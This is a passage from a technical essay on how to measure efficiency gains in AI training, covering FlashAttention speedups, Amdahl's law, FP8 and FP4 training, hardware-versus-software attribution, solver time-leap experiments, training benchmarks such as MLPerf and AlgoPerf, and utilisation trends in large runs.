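The measured speedup depends on the baseline here too. FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7× faster than a version written in the programming language Triton, but only up to 1.3× faster than version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN library. It has little or no advantage over the newest cuDNN, because Zadouri and colleagues worked with Nvidia to add their techniques to that library. The room for further gains on this chip also looks small. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average improvement of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases, though one part of the computation became slightly slower.

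### Kernel fusion and overlap

FlashAttention combines two techniques that programmers use throughout AI software. The first, kernel fusion, merges several steps into one kernel that reads the data from main memory and writes it back only once. If three kernels each change every number in a list, fusing them cuts the reads and writes to a third without changing the arithmetic, so a memory-bound computation can become up to three times faster. In GPT-2's attention, PyTorch ran five kernels: a matrix multiplication, masking (hiding later tokens), softmax, dropout (setting some weights to zero at random) and another multiplication. Dao and colleagues' single fused kernel was 7.6× faster. Fusion alone would have saved less time in training, because the kernel would still have had to write out the intermediate results for the backward pass. Tiling and recomputation removed that need.

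Overlap means moving data while the chip calculates, instead of alternating between the two. The time for a step then falls from the sum of the two durations towards the longer one, so overlap can at most double the speed, and only if both take equally long. Chips can also exchange the results of one part of a model while they work on the next. Within a chip, FlashAttention-3 assigns some threads only to fetching data and others only to calculating. When Shah and colleagues removed this division, speed fell from 661 to 570 trillion FLOP/s, so the division had increased speed by a factor of 1.16.

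### From a faster kernel to a faster run

A training run consists of many steps, and speeding up one of them leaves the rest as slow as before. If a step takes a share f of the running time and becomes s times faster, then

gain for the whole run = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which Williams and colleagues cite as the best-known example of reasoning from bottlenecks. If attention takes 30% of a run's time and becomes 3× faster, the run takes 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 of its former time, a speedup of 1.25×. Even infinitely fast attention would speed up the run by only 1.43×.

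Dao's measurements of whole training runs on eight A100s show the effect. The figures are in trillion FLOP/s per chip:

| Model size and context | Without FlashAttention | FlashAttention | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2k tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 8k tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 2k tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 8k tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 |

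FlashAttention-2 computes attention about twice as fast as its predecessor. For the smaller model, it sped up training by only 4% with a 2k-token context and by 29% with an 8k-token context. By the formula, these figures imply that attention had been taking about 7% of the running time at 2k tokens and 45% at 8k. The two versions together sped up training by 1.4× at 2k tokens and 3.1× at 8k, so the gain from FlashAttention depends on context length, even for one model on one machine.

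These speeds also depend on a counting convention. In a language model, each token attends only to earlier ones, so a good kernel skips about half of the attention scores. Dao counts all of them, as is customary, and acknowledges that one could argue for counting only half. He reports a utilisation of 72% for the larger model with the long context. Counting half the scores would lower that to about 60% without changing the measured hours.

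### Longer contexts and larger models

Measuring an improvement by the ratio of old time to new time assumes that people keep doing the same task. Gundlach argues that much of the benefit of faster attention and of better ways to divide work among chips is that they make it practical to train models that would otherwise have been too large. On this view, developers have good reason to invest in such methods even if they do little to reduce the resources needed for a fixed task.

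The memory that standard attention needs grows with the square of the context length, whereas FlashAttention's grows in proportion to it. At 65,536 tokens, one score matrix in a 16-bit format takes up 8.6 GB, and the matrices for 16 heads take up 137 GB, more than an A100 can hold. Standard attention ran out of memory before that length in Dao and colleagues' tests, so they had no running time from which to calculate a speedup. FlashAttention also improved results on Path-X, a test in which the model reads an image as 16,384 pixels and judges whether a line connects two points. Earlier Transformers had either run out of memory or done no better than guessing, which gives 50%. Dao and colleagues used FlashAttention to train one that scored 61.4%.

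Developers can also use a speed-up to train a better model. Dao and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 with a context of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. Training took 3.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for Megatron-LM with the shorter context, and the resulting model predicted text better. With attention included, the longer context raised the operations required per token by a factor of about 1.4, but running time fell by a factor of 1.3. An analyst who later finds that long-context models perform better may credit their design, although the kernel made that design practical to train.

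It is hard to establish how much developers would have achieved without these kernels, because they might have found other ways to save memory, used more chips, or settled for approximate attention. The line between reducing the resources a task needs and making new tasks possible is also blurry. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the speedup grew from 1.4× to 3.1× as the context went from 2k to 8k tokens, and at some greater length the old method would have stopped working. A comparison fixed at 2k tokens, a normal context length when FlashAttention appeared, would include only the smallest of these gains.

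## How should a move to lower-precision arithmetic be counted?

FlashAttention saves time by moving less data for the same arithmetic. Developers can also save time by storing each number in fewer bits, which speeds up both the arithmetic and the data movement. This does not change the FLOP count, because a multiplication counts as one FLOP whether the numbers have 32 bits or 4.

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its digits. More exponent bits widen the range of values, and more mantissa bits make the steps between them finer.

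| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 |

FP4 is so coarse that its only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. But circuits for short numbers are small, so more fit on a chip. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by Nvidia, lists the company's GB200 chips as nominally twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and four times as fast in FP4. On the newer GB300, FP4 is nominally six times as fast as BF16.

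Using fewer bits can disrupt training. Numbers beyond the format's range overflow, and very small ones become zero. Rounding can also erase small updates to parameters. Just above 1, BF16 values are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to a parameter equal to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. Developers therefore usually keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32 and convert it to a shorter format for each multiplication.

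Unusually large values, or outliers, also reduce accuracy. Before converting a group of numbers, software divides them by a scaling factor so that the largest just fits the format's range. If the largest is 60, FP4 needs a factor of 10. The smallest positive value it can then represent is 5, so anything below 2.5 in magnitude rounds to zero.

### Recipes for FP8 and FP4

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 mostly in FP8. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company limited the damage from outliers by giving each small block of numbers its own scaling factor. A block is either 128 consecutive activations for one token or a 128 × 128 square of parameters.

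They also had to work around a weakness in their H800 chips, a variant of the H100. A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and in FP8 these chips keep only about 14 bits of the running sum. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the partial sum to FP32 registers after every 128 products. Embeddings, normalisation, attention and a few other sensitive parts stay in BF16 or FP32.

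DeepSeek tested the recipe on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The loss stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 run's, which is about as much as two runs might differ by chance.

FP4 needs more elaborate measures. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, groups numbers into blocks of only 16, with an FP8 scaling factor for each block and a further FP32 factor for each matrix. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* adds a transformation that spreads outliers across neighbouring values, and rounds gradients (the adjustments computed in the backward pass) up or down at random. A gradient of 2.2 becomes 3 one time in five and 2 otherwise, so rounding errors average out instead of accumulating in one direction.

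Nvidia's team used this recipe to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, keeping 16% of the linear layers (those that multiply by a matrix of parameters) in BF16. For most of the run, the loss was less than 1% higher than in an FP8 run, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On coding tests, the FP4 model averaged 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, a difference that may be noise.

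Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several FP4 recipes. After a trillion tokens, the loss was less than 1.2% above BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% above it for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. These runs kept the last 15% of layers in BF16. When every layer of the smaller model used FP4, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. Short experiments are therefore poor evidence of how much FP4 raises the loss in a long run.

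### From nominal to measured speed

These safeguards take time, which is one reason the measured gains are well below the nominal ones. NVIDIA's *GEMM Profiling Tutorial* times the main matrix multiplications in one layer of a 5-billion-parameter Transformer on a B300 chip. The times below are in milliseconds for the forward pass, and the last column compares FP4 with FP8:

| Step | FLOP (trillions) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Gain, FP8 to FP4 |
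|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 1.60 | 1.071 | 0.579 | 0.392 | 1.48× |
| Attention output | 0.53 | 0.307 | 0.269 | 0.256 | 1.05× |
| Feed-forward, first matrix | 2.13 | 1.393 | 0.924 | 0.635 | 1.46× |
| Feed-forward, second matrix | 2.13 | 1.426 | 1.076 | 0.649 | 1.66× |

According to Nvidia's specifications, FP4 is two to three times as fast as FP8. The actual speedup ranges from 1.05× to 1.66×, and it is smallest for the smallest matrix, where converting the numbers takes nearly as much time as the faster arithmetic saves.

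Over a whole training step, these multiplications require about 460 trillion FLOP in every format. They take 306 milliseconds in BF16 and 155 in FP4, so switching to FP4 gives a 1.98× gain in time and no gain in FLOP. When NVIDIA converted the numbers beforehand and timed only the multiplications, FP4 was 3.48× as fast as BF16. The conversion therefore removes a large part of the speedup.

Finer scaling also reduces the speedup. On an H200, an FP8 recipe with one scaling factor per matrix sped up the multiplications by 1.58×, while one with a factor for each small block, as in DeepSeek's method, sped them up by 1.40×. Lockwood argues in *Low precision training* that developers have to accept the slower recipes because training with coarser factors can become unstable.

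Lower precision speeds up a full training run less than it speeds up the matrix multiplications, because attention, normalisation and communication between chips usually stay in higher precision. In NVIDIA's tests on H100s, FP8 sped up Llama 3 training by 1.30× at 8 billion parameters, 1.43× at 70 billion and 1.53× at 405 billion. Larger models spend more of their time on large multiplications, which benefit most. On B200s, FP8 with blocks of 32 numbers gave speedups of 1.28× to 1.37×.

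### Why advertised peaks mislead

A chip has a different peak throughput for each number format, and makers often quote the most flattering figure. The H100's listed BF16 peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s relies on "structured sparsity", a pattern in which two of every four parameters are zero. Ordinary training does not use it, so the relevant peak is about 989 trillion. The listed figure is easy to misread because 1,979 trillion is also the H100's FP8 peak without sparsity.

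A run that achieves 400 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 has a utilisation of 40% against the correct peak and 20% against the advertised one. Using the advertised peak matters more when an analyst estimates FLOP from chip-hours, because assuming 40% utilisation of that peak would double the estimate. This problem also affects estimates for GPT-2-level models.

Peak FLOP/s figures also complicate comparisons over time. Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years in FP32. For the 91 chips with FP16 figures, it doubled every 2.30 years, not a statistically significant difference. But neither trend includes the jump when developers switch formats. The A100's peak is 16 times as high in BF16 matrix multiplication as in ordinary FP32 arithmetic. A 16-fold gain would take almost ten years at the FP32 rate, although part of the A100's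 difference comes from its specialised matrix units.

### Hardware or software?

Lower precision speeds up training only if the chip supports the format and the training recipe keeps the run stable. According to the Kempner Institute's documentation for its training software, FP8 requires an H100 or newer GPU and gives no speed-up on an A100.

This makes the split between hardware and software depend on the order in which we count the changes. Suppose a developer moves from BF16 on an A100 to FP8 on an H100. The H100's peak BF16 throughput is 3.2 times the A100's, and we assume utilisation stays the same. For a model like Llama 3 70B, FP8 then gives a further 1.43×, for a total of 4.5×. If we count the chip first, hardware contributes 3.2× and software 1.43×. If we count the switch to FP8 first, software contributes nothing on the A100, and we attribute the whole 4.5× to hardware.

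Byrnes gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A company buys chips that can run a lower-precision format, then finds a way to train in that format without losing much performance, which cuts the price by 1.3×. He would credit the hardware, because outsiders will already see the higher peak throughput per dollar in the chip data, and crediting the software too would count the gain twice.

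The same idea can also count as software progress in one chip generation and hardware progress in the next. DeepSeek had to write software for its block-wise scaling because its chips did not support it directly, but Nvidia built a similar method into its next generation of chips.

A measured example shows how much the choice matters. In NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, each B200 trained Llama 3 8B at 1,165 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 1,850 trillion in NVFP4, with the final four layers left in BF16. That is a gain of 1.59×. (Part of it came from the memory saved, which let each chip process twice as many texts at a time.)

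An analyst who credits the hardware divides each speed by the peak for its format. The B200's peak is about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 9,000 trillion in FP4, so utilisation falls from 52% to 21%. By this accounting, hardware improved 4× and software got 2.5× worse, even though the chip was the same and engineers had made the run faster.

Crediting the software avoids this odd result. The chip did not change, so the whole 1.59× counts as a non-FLOP gain. Measured against the BF16 peak, utilisation rises from 52% to 82%. With more of the work in FP4 it could pass 100%, so the usual ceiling on gains from utilisation no longer applies. But the result depends on the test machine, since an A100 would show no gain.

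### Weighting operations by their bits

Another option is to keep counting operations but charge less for those on shorter numbers. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, adapt the 6ND rule this way:

C = (6/16) × N × D × P

where P is the number of bits. At 16 bits this is the usual 6ND, and at 8 bits the cost is half as much.

This formula gives 4.8 × 10²² for training Llama 3 8B on a trillion tokens in BF16. If 28 of the model's 32 layers use NVFP4 and the other four use BF16, the average precision is 5.5 bits and the total falls to 1.65 × 10²². The gain is 2.9×, far more than the measured 1.59×.

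Like a plain FLOP count, a bit-weighted count does not require analysts to know which machine was used. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), a theoretical study of training with random rounding, also weights computation by the number of bits. But the speed of real chips does not follow the formula closely. On the GB200, 6-bit formats have the same nominal speed as 8-bit ones, so a developer who moves from 8 bits to 6 reduces the weighted count by a quarter but saves no arithmetic time. On the GB300, halving the bits from 8 to 4 nominally triples the speed. Kumar and colleagues themselves note that halving precision usually gives less than a 2× gain in practice, and that it saves no computation unless the chip supports the format.

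Bit-weighting also limits the progress that lower precision can contribute. A number needs at least one bit, so moving down from 16 bits can reduce the weighted compute by at most 16×.

### Adjusting for the loss

None of these counts includes the damage to the model. If an FP4 run is faster but ends with a higher loss, it has not reached the same performance, and the speed-up overstates the efficiency gain. Kumar and colleagues model the damage as a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters trained at P bits performs like a full-precision model with

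N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

parameters, where γ measures how sensitive training is to rounding. The cube is there because the parameters, the activations and the attention computation each lose some precision.

With a fixed weighted budget and a fixed amount of data, halving P allows twice as many parameters. The best precision is therefore the one that maximises (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P, which happens when P is about 1.9 × γ. Kumar and colleagues put the best precision at 7 to 8 bits, which implies that γ is about 3.9. With that value, the cost of matching a 16-bit model on the same data is:

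| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Parameters needed | Weighted cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1× | 1 | 1× |
| 8 | 66% | 1.4× | 0.72 | 1.4× |
| 4 | 26% | 3.6× | 0.90 | 1.1× |

The adjusted gains are much smaller than the 2× and 4× from bit-weighting alone. In plain FLOP, the move would look like a drop in efficiency, because the 8-bit model needs 1.4 times as many operations to reach the same loss.

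These numbers may not hold for other models, formats or training recipes. Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to models with at most 220 million parameters, using simulated integer formats and rounding only in the forward pass, though they checked its predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the law's predictions deviated significantly from results with floating-point formats, where exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size each have their own effect. Better recipes also reduce the loss of quality from low precision. *QuEST* (2025), which introduced an improved method for training with few bits, moved the best trade-off to about 4 bits. Its gain over earlier methods at the same number of bits is a software gain even by a strict definition, because only the recipe differs.

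A FLOP count can capture that kind of improvement. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, an older 4-bit format with the same nominal speed but larger blocks and coarser scaling factors. After a trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model's loss was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 than in BF16, and 2.5% higher in MXFP4 than in BF16. The MXFP4 run needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 run's loss, so switching from MXFP4 to NVFP4 reduces the FLOP needed by a factor of 1.36.

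The same result gives a rough way to adjust the 1.59× speed-up measured on Llama 3 8B. If closing each percentage point of the loss gap takes 36% more tokens, closing a 1.5% gap takes 1.36^1.5, or about 1.59, times as many tokens, which cancels the speed-up. At the 1.2% gap that Agrusa and colleagues achieved, the adjusted gain would be 1.1× if their recipe ran equally fast. This estimate combines results from different 8-billion-parameter models, and closing the last part of a gap probably takes more tokens than closing the first.

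If performance is measured by test scores, little adjustment is needed. NVIDIA found that Llama 3 8B did about as well on four standard tests after training in NVFP4 as after training in BF16, so by that measure the full 1.59× gain counts. However, test scores are noisier than the loss and can miss a small decline. For FP8, the choice between loss and test scores matters less because the loss penalty is so small. In a comparison by PyTorch, a run of 2,500 steps took 24 hours in FP8 and 31 hours 19 minutes in BF16. The FP8 run ended with a slightly lower loss (2.864 against 2.881), so the 1.3× gain needs no correction.

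The most informative measure of a change in precision is therefore the time needed to reach a stated loss on a named chip, with the number formats listed. That time reflects both the faster arithmetic and any harm to the loss. It can also reflect mixed strategies, such as training mostly in FP4 and switching to BF16 near the end, which Nvidia's team found reduces the loss gap. Classing the gain as hardware or software progress is a matter of convention, but the convention has to match the one used for the hardware data. If those data use peak FP4 speed, they already include the gain from moving to FP4.

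## How can running time be compared when the machines keep changing?

A running time measured on a specific chip becomes harder to use once people move to newer chips. To estimate the rate of progress over several years, an analyst can either compare each year's best time on that year's hardware or run old and new software on the same machine.

Comparing running times from different years mixes the effects of better software, faster chips and larger clusters. MLPerf Training is a contest, run by a consortium of companies and universities, to train given models to a given quality in the least time. Its first two rounds were six months apart, and the underlying hardware did not change between them. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) report in *MLPerf Training Benchmark* that the best times on 16 chips improved by 1.3× on average, even though several quality targets had gone up. The number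 of chips used in the fastest entry rose by 5.5× (an average according to the paper's text, a maximum according to a caption). Comparing only the fastest times would therefore have credited software with the effect of larger clusters, although keeping that many chips busy also takes better software.

Comparing algorithms on the same hardware avoids this problem, but the result depends on which hardware is used. For example, FlashAttention-3 is much faster than FlashAttention-2 on an H100 but does not run on a B200.

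### Old and new software on old and new machines

The most informative design is to run both generations of software on both generations of hardware. Here is an invented example:

| | Old machine | New machine | Gain from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 100 hours | 20 hours | 5× |
| New software | 50 hours | 5 hours | 10× |
| Gain from the software | 2× | 4× | |

The total gain is 20×, from 100 hours to 5. If T(s, h) is the time that software s takes on hardware h, we can split the total like this:

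T(old, old) / T(new, new) = [T(old, old) / T(old, new)] × [T(old, new) / T(new, new)]

This calculation changes the machine first and gives 5× for hardware and 4× for software. Changing the software first is equally valid and gives 10× for hardware and 2× for software. The two splits agree only when the new software gives the same gain on both machines. One could take their geometric mean (7.1× for hardware and 2.8× for software), but that choice would be a convention.

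Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, carried out this experiment with programs for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver has to determine whether any combination of true and false values makes a given logical formula true. They ran three old and three new solvers on a 1999 computer with a Pentium III processor and on one they had bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem, and the table gives the number it solved out of 200:

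| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. By that measure, two decades of software progress helped slightly more than two decades of hardware progress. If we count a problem as solved when at least one of the three solvers solved it, both combinations solved 124.

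The split between software and hardware again depends on which is changed first. Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 problems, and new solvers on the new machine solved 191, a gain of 138. The new solvers account for 41 of that gain (30%) if they are introduced before the new machine, but 111 (80%) if they are introduced after it. The shares differ partly because the comparison counts solved problems instead of measuring speed, and a problem may stay unsolved until both the solver and the machine have improved.

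The choice of machine can reverse a ranking. On the 1999 computer, siege does much worse than Grasp, which is seven years older, but on the 2019 computer it does clearly better. The three new solvers also rank in opposite orders on the two machines. MapleSat19, which won an international race for SAT solvers in 2019, did best on the new machine but was the weakest of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

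The experiment ran modern operating systems and compilers on both computers, so it did not measure improvements in those. Many recent test problems were too large for the old machine, so the experiment used only problems that machine could handle. Size would be a bigger problem with language models, since a model worth training today may not fit in the memory of an old chip.

### Twenty years of linear and integer programming

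Linear programming means choosing quantities, such as the amount to ship along each route, to minimise a cost under linear constraints. In mixed-integer programming some of the quantities must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the fastest commercial solver of about 2001 with the fastest of 2020 on each problem.

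To measure the gain from hardware, Koch and colleagues ran an old solver on a Pentium III and on a modern Intel i7. On 33 linear problems, the new machine was 21 times as fast on average, with a range from 16 to nearly 47. With a different algorithm, it was about 20 times as fast, or about 10 times when the new processor was busy with other work. Speed also varies on a single machine because modern processors adjust their clock to the load. Koch and colleagues found that running times often varied by 25% or more.

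To measure the speedup from software, they ran both generations of solvers on the new machine. The 2020 solvers were about 9 times as fast as the older ones on linear problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. Multiplying by the 20× speedup from hardware gives total speedups of about 180× and 1,000×.

The new programs do not run on 32-bit computers, so there is no measurement of the new software on the old machine. The factors of 9 and 50 are therefore gains on 2020 hardware. They would probably be smaller on the Pentium III, since the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores and most of the old ones used only one.

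The factor of 50 also covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both generations solved within 24 hours. In the most recent test collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even with a day on the modern machine. The new solvers averaged 104 seconds (geometric mean) on those 149. We can't calculate a speed-up for a problem that the old software never solved. If we assume that it finished exactly at the time limit, the average gain on that collection is 37× with a one-hour limit and 335× with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues sensibly report the speed-up and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

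Other estimates for integer programming are much higher than Koch and colleagues' 50× in about twenty years, which is a doubling every three and a half years. Hernandez and Brown found that the speed of commercial solvers on fixed hardware doubled every 13 months for 21 years, on a benchmark of 1,892 problems. That compounds to roughly 700,000×. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a similar estimate of 780,000× between 1991 and 2015, as well as 570,000× for hardware between 1993 and 2015.

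Faster progress in the 1990s may explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lodi that found a 68× gain between a solver's 1991 and 2007 versions. Doubling every 13 months would have given about 28,000× over those 16 years. The 1991 version solved only 15% of Lodi's problems before the time limit, which reduced the measured gain. But a time limit also reduced Hernandez and Brown's figure, so the reason the estimates differ so much is unclear. Using the same hardware is evidently not enough to settle a rate of progress, even in a field with well-defined problems and commercial software releases that researchers can run again.

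### Three AI benchmarks scored by time

Several public benchmarks score AI training by the time needed to reach a target. They differ in what an entrant may change:

| | DawnBench | MLPerf Training, closed division | AlgoPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and target | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Model | free | fixed | fixed |
| Training algorithm | free | fixed, apart from listed settings | free |
| Kernels and frameworks | free | free | fixed (PyTorch or JAX) |
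| Type and number of chips | free | free | fixed |

DawnBench, which Stanford University ran in 2017 and 2018, was the most permissive. Stanford DAWN's *An End-to-End Deep Learning Benchmark and Competition* lists model designs, software frameworks, cloud providers and hardware among the things the benchmark was designed to compare. For image classification, an entry only had to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet, with a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses.

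According to Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, the organisers' original submissions took 10 days, 10 hours and 42 minutes and cost $1,112.64. The best entries in April 2018 took less than 30 minutes, and later ones took less than three minutes, which cut wall-clock time by a factor of over 5,000. The gain in cost was far smaller. Entrants competed separately to be fastest and cheapest, and Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, describes an entry that improved on the original submissions by 84× in time and 45× in cost. The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. Hernandez and Brown's 184× reduction in cost would be 88× if it began at $1,112.64.

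We cannot tell from these figures how much of the gain came from software. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) found that entries to DawnBench and the first round of MLPerf used between 2 and 640 processors. Runs on many machines often spent more than half their time on communication, and some of the best entries used as little as a tenth of the capability of the chips' matrix units. An entry can therefore finish very quickly while using its hardware poorly.

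Coleman and colleagues also repeated leading DawnBench entries to check how much the times varied. The standard deviation was at most about 12% of the mean, though some entries missed the accuracy target in one or two runs out of five. In the large MLPerf runs they examined, the time for one pass through the data varied by less than 3%, and most of the variation in total time came from the number of passes needed. A FLOP count would vary for the same reason, so this noise is not specific to timing.

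MLPerf Training was designed to compare hardware and software systems, so its closed division requires every entry to train a mathematically equivalent model with the same training procedure. Entrants can choose their chips, kernels and number formats, and adjust a short list of settings such as the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update). The measured time excludes system start-up, one-off reformatting of the data, and up to 20 minutes of preparing the model, because these would otherwise dominate runs that last only minutes.

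Because the model is fixed, FLOP can change only through the number of passes. Most of the 1.3× improvement on 16 chips was therefore probably a non-FLOP gain, though Mattson and colleagues attribute some of the progress between the two rounds to rule changes. Using very large clusters can increase the FLOP count. The image classifier ResNet-50 needs about 64 passes with batches of around 4,000 images, but can need more than 80 with batches of around 16,000. Mattson and colleagues put the increase in computation at 30%. Entrants accept this because larger batches let them spread the work over more chips and finish sooner. MLPerf's open division also allows new models and training algorithms, so a faster time there can include a FLOP gain.

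AlgoPerf is nearly the reverse of MLPerf's closed division. Entrants supply a training algorithm, and the organisers run it on their own machine with their own models. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) explain in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that they time the entries instead of counting steps because entrants can redefine a step. A step count would also miss the advantage of an algorithm that might use time when the chip would otherwise wait for data, or need so little memory that it can process larger batches. Entrants may not introduce faster GPU kernels or new compiler features, because these could speed up any entry. AlgoPerf therefore deliberately excludes much of the gain that doesn't come from reducing FLOP.

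The benchmark first ran on eight V100 chips and now runs on four A100s. To account for this change, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) reran old entries on the new machine in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*. In the track where one set of settings must work for all nine tasks, the previous winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, came third out of 13, and a corrected version of it came first. This comparison shows whether newer algorithms beat older ones on current hardware, but not whether they would have done so on the V100s.

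Even with the machine and the kernels fixed, the quality of an entrant's own code affects the result. Muon, a recent training algorithm, processes each update with a series of matrix multiplications. In a version written in JAX, each of the four chips repeated the whole calculation. A version in PyTorch divided the calculation among the chips and also used better settings. It scored 0.42, compared with 0.28 for the JAX version, on a scale where 1 means fastest on every task. Most of the gain came from the settings. Dividing the work added 0.017 to the score with the old settings and 0.040 with the new ones, so here too the gain credited to each change depends on which is counted first.

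The results also depend on the target. The PyTorch version of Muon came sixth, but it would have come first if every target had been 12% easier. Making the targets 10% easier cut a standard algorithm's running time to about 5% of the original on predicting ad clicks, but only to about 75% on language modelling.

### The record for large training runs

None of these benchmarks covers training on the scale of the largest language models. For those models, the best available evidence is utilisation, which can be compared across machines because it divides out the number of chips and their peak speed. The first five rows of this table are second-hand figures from a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, who says that the AI model Claude 4.6 wrote most of the comment, with many human revisions. The last row is from the Beam developers' own technical report.

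| Year | Model or training software | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | 1 V100 | 30% |
| 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| 2024 | MegaScale (ByteDance) | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| 2025 | Llama 4 (Meta) | 32,000 H100 | 39% |
| 2026 | Beam | B300 | 21% |

Utilisation shows no clear upward trend. The commenter's five figures vary by less than 2×, and Beam's figure widens the range to 2.6×. From Megatron-LM to Llama 4, utilisation rose by only 1.3× in six years. Peak speed per chip rose nearly 8×, from 125 trillion FLOP/s on the V100 to about 989 trillion on the H100 in BF16. Together, these two increases raised the speed achieved per chip roughly 10×, from about 38 trillion to 386 trillion FLOP/s.

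The rows are not fully comparable. The commenter describes the Llama 4 figure as "BF16-equivalent", which suggests that the run used another format for at least some of its arithmetic. The same speed would be about 20% of the H100's FP8 peak, a utilisation close to Beam's. More importantly, the Megatron-LM figure of 30% is for a single chip, which spends no time exchanging data with others. Reaching 39% on 32,000 chips is much harder.

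### Twentyfold or less than twofold?

The commenter offered these figures to dispute an earlier version of Byrnes's post, which had estimated that optimisations such as FlashAttention, lower precision and better ways of dividing work among chips could have improved efficiency by up to 20×. The commenter argued that the improvement was about 2×, since utilisation had barely changed. Byrnes accepted the data and in February 2026 rewrote that part of the post to distinguish two comparisons.

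In the revised version, he guesses that a run on one fixed setup could become perhaps 20× faster if the starting point is an early, "slapdash" implementation, and perhaps 3× faster if engineers have already spent some months on it. He expects an outsider would see utilisation stay about level from one year to the next, as it does at his imagined company.

The two figures are compatible because they have different baselines. If a 20× gain came from utilisation alone, the original code could have used at most 5% of the chips' peak. No run in the table is close to that low, presumably because developers don't start an expensive run with such code. The table compares one carefully tuned system with the next, each on its own hardware, so it cannot show how much tuning improved any one of them.

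FlashAttention-3 shows the same contrast on a smaller scale. It raised the best speed on an H100 by 2.5×, but the share of the chip's peak speed it reached was only about 1.2 times the share FlashAttention-2 had reached on the older A100.

The commenter's figures are therefore good evidence about the yearly trend but weak evidence about how much optimisation helps on a given machine. Byrnes's 20× is still not well supported, since he presents it as an impression. His examples are the 3× speed-up that FlashAttention gave some training setups and a 9% gain from installing a newer version of PyTorch in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Another commenter doubts that optimisation could have given even 10×, because FlashAttention speeds up only the attention step, and most of a Transformer's remaining work is large matrix multiplications that already ran fairly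 well.

Multiplying the gains from separate steps also overstates the total speedup. If attention takes 30% of a run's time and communication takes 20%, making each 3× faster speeds up the whole run by 1.5×, rather than the 9× that multiplication would give. Byrnes's larger figure is easier to believe for code that nobody had optimised at all, especially as he includes lower precision, which can shorten a run without raising its utilisation.

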